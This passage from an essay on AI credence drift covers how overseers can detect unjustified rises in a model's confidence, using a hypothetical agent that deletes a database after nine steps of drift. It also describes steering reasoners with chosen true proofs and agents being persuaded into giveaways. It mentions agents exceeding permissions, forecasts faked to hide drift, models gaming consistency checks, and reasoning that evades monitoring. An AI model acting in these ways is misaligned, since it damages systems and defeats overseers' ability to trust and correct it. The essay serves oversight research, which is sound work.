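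A model's information must include at least some of what is stored in its network, because it can name the capital of France without having read it in the conversation. Counting only the text it has read or written so far would therefore be too narrow. Under that definition, the activations would not be part of the model's information, and the drift would be detectable only from outside.

Suppose instead that the reasoner is the whole network. The activations are then its own information, and it has enough computing power to use them, because a probe needs far less calculation than the network does. But the network lacks information about which activations to combine and how. Cox and colleagues learned this from 500 past examples for each task, which the model had never seen. So even on this reading, the drift is detectable only from outside until the model learns how to combine the activations.

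The network had the information and the computing power, but these weren't necessarily enough for it to foresee its drift. The person who gave every 40-digit number a 10% chance of being prime also had both, yet couldn't foresee their drift until they had the prime number theorem or some past results.

The reading that seems to me the most useful for judging fault would be put in terms of use.

One definition of the reasoner's information includes everything the network can use to answer a question when someone asks it. If the model still forecasts 60% after researchers have asked in several sensible ways, only an outside observer can detect the drift. If one of those ways gets the model to answer 90%, it could have foreseen the drift.

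One failed forecast is weak evidence, because a model may hold information that it doesn't report. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) altered the activations of two large models to insert a concept such as "bread", then asked whether the models noticed an inserted thought. Qwen3-235B reported noticing something in 4% to 54% of its coherent replies, depending on where in the network they inserted the concept, but it named the right concept in at most 14%. Three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Even when the models answered "no", their middle layers often favoured "yes" far more than they did without an inserted concept. Likewise, a model might detect that its current answer is unstable but not which way it will move.

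We could also treat the network and the probe as one system. If developers show the model the probe's reading, and the model has good reason to trust it, the model can foresee the drift, as the person with the pencil can once the onlooker turns the laptop round.

Song and colleagues' definition doesn't settle whether an outsider may use a probe in the comparison. A probe takes almost no computation to run, but someone first has to train it on many past runs. If a trained probe counts as special knowledge of the situation, the outsider can't use it, and the model might have privileged access to a conclusion even though the probe predicts it better than the model does.

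### How to test for foreseen drift

Predicting a model's answer doesn't show that its credence drifts. A perfect probe could predict every conclusion of a model whose credences don't drift on average, as the onlooker with the laptop could for the 40-digit numbers. To find out whether the model could foresee a drift, researchers would need its credence before reasoning, its credence afterwards, and its own forecast of that later credence. The ethical dilemmas come closest, but they measure how often a model chooses an action, not its credence in a claim that could be true or false.

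A direct test could use several hundred yes-or-no questions whose answers researchers can check. For each question, and in a new conversation each time, they would ask the model to do three things:

- state its credence immediately, on two separate occasions;
- forecast, without reasoning, the average credence it would state after reasoning at length;
- reason at length and then state its credence, 20 times over.

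They would then fit the line

average later credence − first immediate credence = a + b × (forecast − second immediate credence)

If b is zero, the model's forecasts don't help predict how its credence will change. If b is 1 and a is zero, the forecasts are right on average. The test needs two immediate credences because a chance error in a single one would affect both sides of the equation. If that credence were too low, both the real change and the forecast change would look too large, and such errors would make b positive even if the model had no foresight. If the real changes have a standard deviation of 10 points and the forecast changes have one of 5, a b of 0.2 would be two standard errors above zero with about 400 questions.

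Researchers would put the same questions to several outsiders: a different model trained on records of the first model's credences before and after reasoning, a near-twin with the same training, and a probe. None should use more computation per question than the first model uses for its own forecast, and the researchers would have to decide in advance whether to count the computation used to train the probe.

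If the model predicted its changes better than all of these outsiders, it would have privileged access to its own drift. If it only matched them, it could still foresee the drift but would have no advantage over them. If the outsiders succeeded and the model kept predicting that its credence would stay the same, only outsiders could detect the drift. Researchers could then train the model on its own records, as Binder and colleagues did, and test whether it had learned to foresee the drift on new questions.

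## Why does drift that an AI could not have foreseen still matter to its overseers?

Overseers need to know whether they can rely on a model's conclusions, and drift can make those conclusions unreliable even if the model reasoned well. They have to correct for drift the model could not have foreseen, just as someone whose bathroom scale reads two kilos heavy has to subtract two kilos.

### Nine steps to a deleted database

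Suppose an AI that manages a company's computers finds an old database it could delete to free up space. Its instructions don't make clear whether it may. Its developers have set it to go ahead once its credence that it has permission exceeds 0.90. That credence starts at 0.82 and rises by 0.01 with each step of reasoning, although the AI learns nothing new. After nine steps its credence reaches 0.91, so it deletes the database.

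Suppose also that the AI's first credence, 0.82, was right on average, so that it has permission in 82 of every 100 such cases. A threshold of 0.90 makes sense if an unauthorised deletion does nine times as much harm as an authorised one does good. At a credence of 0.91, the AI expects 100 deletions to bring 91 units of good and 81 of harm, a net gain of 10. They will actually bring 82 units of good and 162 of harm, a net loss of 80. The drift matters this much only because it carries the credence past the threshold; if the credence had risen from 0.50 to 0.59, the AI would not have deleted the database.

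The overseers might ask the AI whether it noticed any bias in its reasoning, and it might sincerely answer no. That answer is weak evidence against drift, because an AI that can't detect its drift would give the same one. Suppose it would answer no 99% of the time without drift and 95% with it. An overseer who thought drift was 50% likely should still think it 49% likely afterward.

In practice, the AI's credence would also rise and fall for other reasons, so the AI could hardly notice the drift within a single run. Overseers with records of many runs could notice it.

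Real agents also repeatedly exceed their permissions. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) ran each task four times and measured the agents' actions, not their beliefs. On tasks where a model overstepped its permission at least once, it did so in about 83 to 86% of runs on average, except for one model that rarely finished its tasks. Someone who has watched one run go wrong can therefore expect the same task to go wrong again, but an agent that doesn't remember earlier runs has no such warning.

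A constant rise of 0.01 per step may be unrealistic. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far a model's behaviour in long conversations differed from a reference model's, and found that the gap tended to level off. If each rise in the AI's credence were a tenth smaller than the one before, its credence would approach 0.92, and it would delete the database after 16 steps. If each rise were a fifth smaller, its credence would approach 0.87, and it would never delete the database.

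### Who can foresee the drift, and what can they do?

| Who can foresee the drift | Possible remedy |
|---|---|
| The AI and its overseers | The AI corrects its credence, and the overseers check that it has |
| Only the AI | The overseers ask it for forecasts and compare them with the results |
| Only the overseers | They correct the credence themselves or tell the AI about the drift |
| Nobody | The overseers limit what the AI can do on the strength of its credence |

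If the AI knows that nine steps of reasoning will raise its confidence by nine percentage points without justification, it can subtract those points. If it knows this and still deletes the database at 0.91 confidence, the overseers can call it irrational as well as unreliable.

When only the AI can foresee the drift, the overseers depend on its willingness to tell them. Before it starts reasoning, they can ask what credence it expects to reach, and later they can check how accurate its forecasts were. A series of honest forecasts and results would soon let the overseers foresee the drift too. An AI that wanted to delete the database could forecast that its credence would not change, but the records would eventually show that its forecasts were wrong.

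When only the overseers can foresee the drift, they could correct for it by subtracting 0.01 from the AI's credence for every step, which would keep it at 0.82 however long the AI went on thinking. They could also give the AI the figure so that it could make the correction itself. Raising the threshold for acting to 0.95 would only cause a delay, with the AI acting after 14 steps instead of nine.

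Nobody can foresee the drift on the first day a new model is in use, because nobody has any records of the model yet. The overseers can start keeping records, and in the meantime they can back up the database or require a person to approve each deletion. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a related problem, in which permission a user gave for one purpose gradually extends to other purposes. It argues that the user's control depends partly on whether the permission expires or is reviewed when the agent enters a new context.

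For the database, the simplest remedy is for the AI to ask its overseers. They decide what it may do, so they can settle the question, and the AI has to wait only briefly. If the AI were judging whether a new drug was safe, they couldn't settle the question, because they wouldn't know the answer either.

### Steering a belief with true statements

Someone who can predict how an AI's credence will change may also be able to steer it. A person who knew about the drift and wanted the database deleted could, instead of forging a permission, keep the AI thinking about the question for nine steps, perhaps by asking it harmless questions about the database.

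Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* proves a more general result about a reasoner that has computable credences in mathematical claims and conditionalizes on each proof it sees. A "troll" shows it only correct proofs, but chooses which ones to show and in what order.

Suppose the reasoner is 50% confident of a claim A that nobody has proved or refuted. The troll picks a theorem T whose proof the reasoner hasn't seen, and in which its credence is 50% whether or not A is true. Since T is true, "if A, then T" is true as well, and the troll proves only that. This rules out the possibility that A is true and T is false:

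| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| A true, T true | 25% | 33.3% |
| A true, T false | 25% | 0% |
| A false, T true | 25% | 33.3% |
| A false, T false | 25% | 33.3% |

The reasoner's credence in A falls from 50% to 33.3%, though it had no reason to expect a fall on average. It gave "if A, then T" a 75% chance of being true and a 25% chance of being false. Learning that it was true would lower the reasoner's credence in A to 33.3%, and learning that it was false would raise it to 100%, which average to 50% when weighted by those chances. The troll could foresee the fall because it knew that T was a theorem.

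Each further proof of this kind can halve the odds of A again, so ten of them would bring the credence below 0.1%. The troll can push the credence back up by using the same trick on the claim that A is false. In this example, a proof of T itself would return A to 50%, so the troll's influence depends on withholding that proof.

The troll can always find a suitable theorem if the reasoner never gives a theorem zero credence. If no such theorem existed, a program could use the reasoner's credences to separate the provable sentences of arithmetic from the refutable ones, which no program can do.

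In *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, Demski considers a simple troll that works through all the theorems in turn, without looking for especially damaging ones. The troll can still drive a reasoner's credence in an undecidable claim as low as it likes, even if the reasoner has far more processing power. The reasoner can protect itself by proving the theorems before the troll presents them. But Demski's main worry is that the reasoner's own search might turn up proofs in a misleading order, even without a troll.

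A natural defence is to allow for how someone chose the proofs, as Demski's listener does with a clever arguer. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes Sam Eisenstat's way of doing this. His reasoner treats the proofs as if sentences were drawn at random, each with its own fixed weight, skipping any that contradict earlier draws. When a proof arrives, the reasoner updates on the fact that this sentence was drawn next, which is more informative than the fact that it is true.

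Suppose a claim has a weight of 2% and its negation a weight of 1%. Until the draws settle the question, there is always at least a 2% chance that the claim will come up next, so the reasoner's credence in it can't fall below 2%. There is likewise always at least a 1% chance that the negation will come up next, so the credence can't rise above 99%. The credence converges to a value that depends on which sentences are eventually announced, not on their order.

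This still leaves a troll plenty of room between 2% and 99%. A comment on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* points out another limit. Because the weights add up to 1, at most 99 sentences can have a weight above 1%, so the lower bound for every other sentence is 1% or less. Demski himself came to doubt the original theorem's model of a limited reasoner, as he explains in *Questioning GLS-Coherence*.

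People can steer language models with much cruder methods. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* recounts how customers of an office vending business repeatedly persuaded the Claude agent running it to cut prices and give away stock, until the business went broke. Geng and colleagues found that models given texts chosen by someone else changed their opinions more when the reading was longer and more coherent. A person who controls the reading list can therefore steer a model through the list's length and arrangement as well as its content.

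### How a weaker observer can catch a stronger reasoner

Overseers who can't work out the right answer can sometimes still show that an AI is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for pairs of answers that couldn't both be right. They tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who should win. Yet in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, Leela's evaluations of the different versions differed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1.

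Another check resembles a test for drift. If a program plays the move it rates best, its evaluation of the game should hardly change. In a position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68%, but after its recommended move it put the chance at zero. A novice could run this test. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

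*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) applied ten checks to forecasts of real events. One tests whether the upward and downward changes a model should expect in its credence cancel out when weighted by their probability. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed this check on 47% of cases built from forecasting websites and 45% of those built from news articles. An inconsistency counted as a failure if it was at least as bad as giving two rival outcomes a total probability of 110%.

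Failing that check was a poor predictor of a forecaster's accuracy. When Paleka and colleagues measured inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee from it, its correlation with the Brier score was 0.20 on the website questions and −0.11 on the news questions. A second measure of inconsistency gave correlations of 0.77 and 0.06. A check on whether conditional probabilities multiply correctly predicted accuracy much better, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71, though the researchers tested only a small range of forecasters.

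Newer models are more consistent. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven of them for the probability of an event and, in separate conversations, for the probabilities needed to calculate it. The direct and calculated answers differed by less than 2 points on average for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. This correlation is partly inevitable, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

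A gap between the direct and calculated answers doesn't show which one to trust. When the gap was large, the calculated answer was usually closer to the truth for Gemini 3.8 Flash, while the direct answer was better on average for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The test was small, so a larger one might not find the same differences between models.

Checks like these could miss the drift about the database. At the start, the AI might give a probability of 0.82 that it has permission and 0.18 that it doesn't. Nine steps later, it might give 0.91 and 0.09. Each pair adds up to 1, so the overseers would have to compare answers from different times to find the problem.

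Models may also start passing the easy checks while still making mistakes. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested did very well on two simple consistency measures. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question would pass several of Paleka and colleagues' checks, including the one on expected change. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that a model can be perfectly coherent and still have terrible beliefs.

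### Should overseers remove a drift that does no harm?

Some drift is an improvement, and correcting it can make a good reasoner worse. Suppose the AI's first credence was too cautious, and it has permission in 91 of every 100 cases. Nine steps of reasoning then raise its credence by nine points to the right figure. Overseers who subtract those nine points would stop the AI from doing useful work and lose 10 units of good for every 100 cases.

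The credences alone don't show whether the earlier figure of 0.82 or the later figure of 0.91 is right. Letting the AI act gains 10 units per 100 cases if 0.91 is right and loses 80 if 0.82 is right, so the overseers should be at least 89% sure that 0.91 is right before they allow it. They could find out which figure is right by checking whether the AI had permission in a sample of past cases.

Removing contradictions from a model's forecasts can make them less accurate. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) compared ways of reconciling a model's forecasts of related events. A language model with no training for the task removed every contradiction they measured, but the Brier score became 4% worse. They then trained a model to reconcile the forecasts after reading the reasoning behind them. It removed 82 to 90% of the inconsistency and improved the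 score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%, which suggests that a correction works better when it accounts for why the forecasts disagree.

Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to satisfy one or two consistency checks. The forecasts did better on those checks, but not reliably on others, and didn't become reliably more accurate. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes the opposite approach, training a model on how events turned out. One measure of inconsistency fell by 15% overall, although the model became less consistent in its forecasts for events and their negations.

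A reasoner can also act better while becoming less sure. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives an example in which a probe read an agent's beliefs about location before and after the agent reasoned. The entropy of those beliefs, a measure of uncertainty, rose from 0.26 to 1.57, yet the expected gap in value between the agent's action and the best one fell from 2.39 to 0.21. An overseer who pushed the agent back towards its earlier confidence might have undone the improvement. This single example shows only that such cases occur.

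### Can overseers keep their advantage?

As AI systems get faster, their overseers will lose the advantage that the onlooker had with the laptop, but they may keep other advantages for longer. A model that forgets each run can't make up for the missing records by thinking faster. Its overseers can also ask it the same question in separate conversations or read its activations with a probe. But developers may give a model long-term memory to make it more useful, and it could then study its own record. Overseers also have to start collecting records again when a new model replaces the old one, because the old model's drift may not carry over.

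Records of a model's reasoning are useful only if they reflect what drives its behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, a finding based largely on tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring.

The amount of drift a test finds can also depend on whether the model reasons before answering. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned a small model on data that was 75% harmful and measured how much more self-interested its answers became. The change was 21 percentage points when the model answered immediately, but only 5 points after 256 tokens of reasoning. The reasoning may have hidden the change or partly corrected it. Reasoning also moved the score of the model trained on no harmful data towards the top of the scale, which left less room for a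 difference.

Training a model not to drift creates a similar difficulty. Kim and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can reduce measured drift, but it acts on what the model expresses. If the developers penalise the AI whenever its stated credence rises without new evidence, it might stop drifting, or it might learn to write 0.82 at every step and still delete the database after the ninth. The overseers could catch this by comparing its actions with its stated credences, since an AI that acts at 0.82 isn't following a threshold of 0.90. An AI that had learned to invent a plausible new reason for every rise would be harder to catch.

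Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained to pass consistency checks might learn to satisfy them without forecasting any better. They suggest having an adversary generate new checks that it expects the model to fail. Fluri and colleagues used this kind of search on Leela and found up to nine times as many failures of the more serious kinds as they did by picking cases at random. Fluri and colleagues also caution that finding no failures doesn't show there are none. Overseers who can't find a drift therefore still have reason to make the AI ask before it deletes anything.
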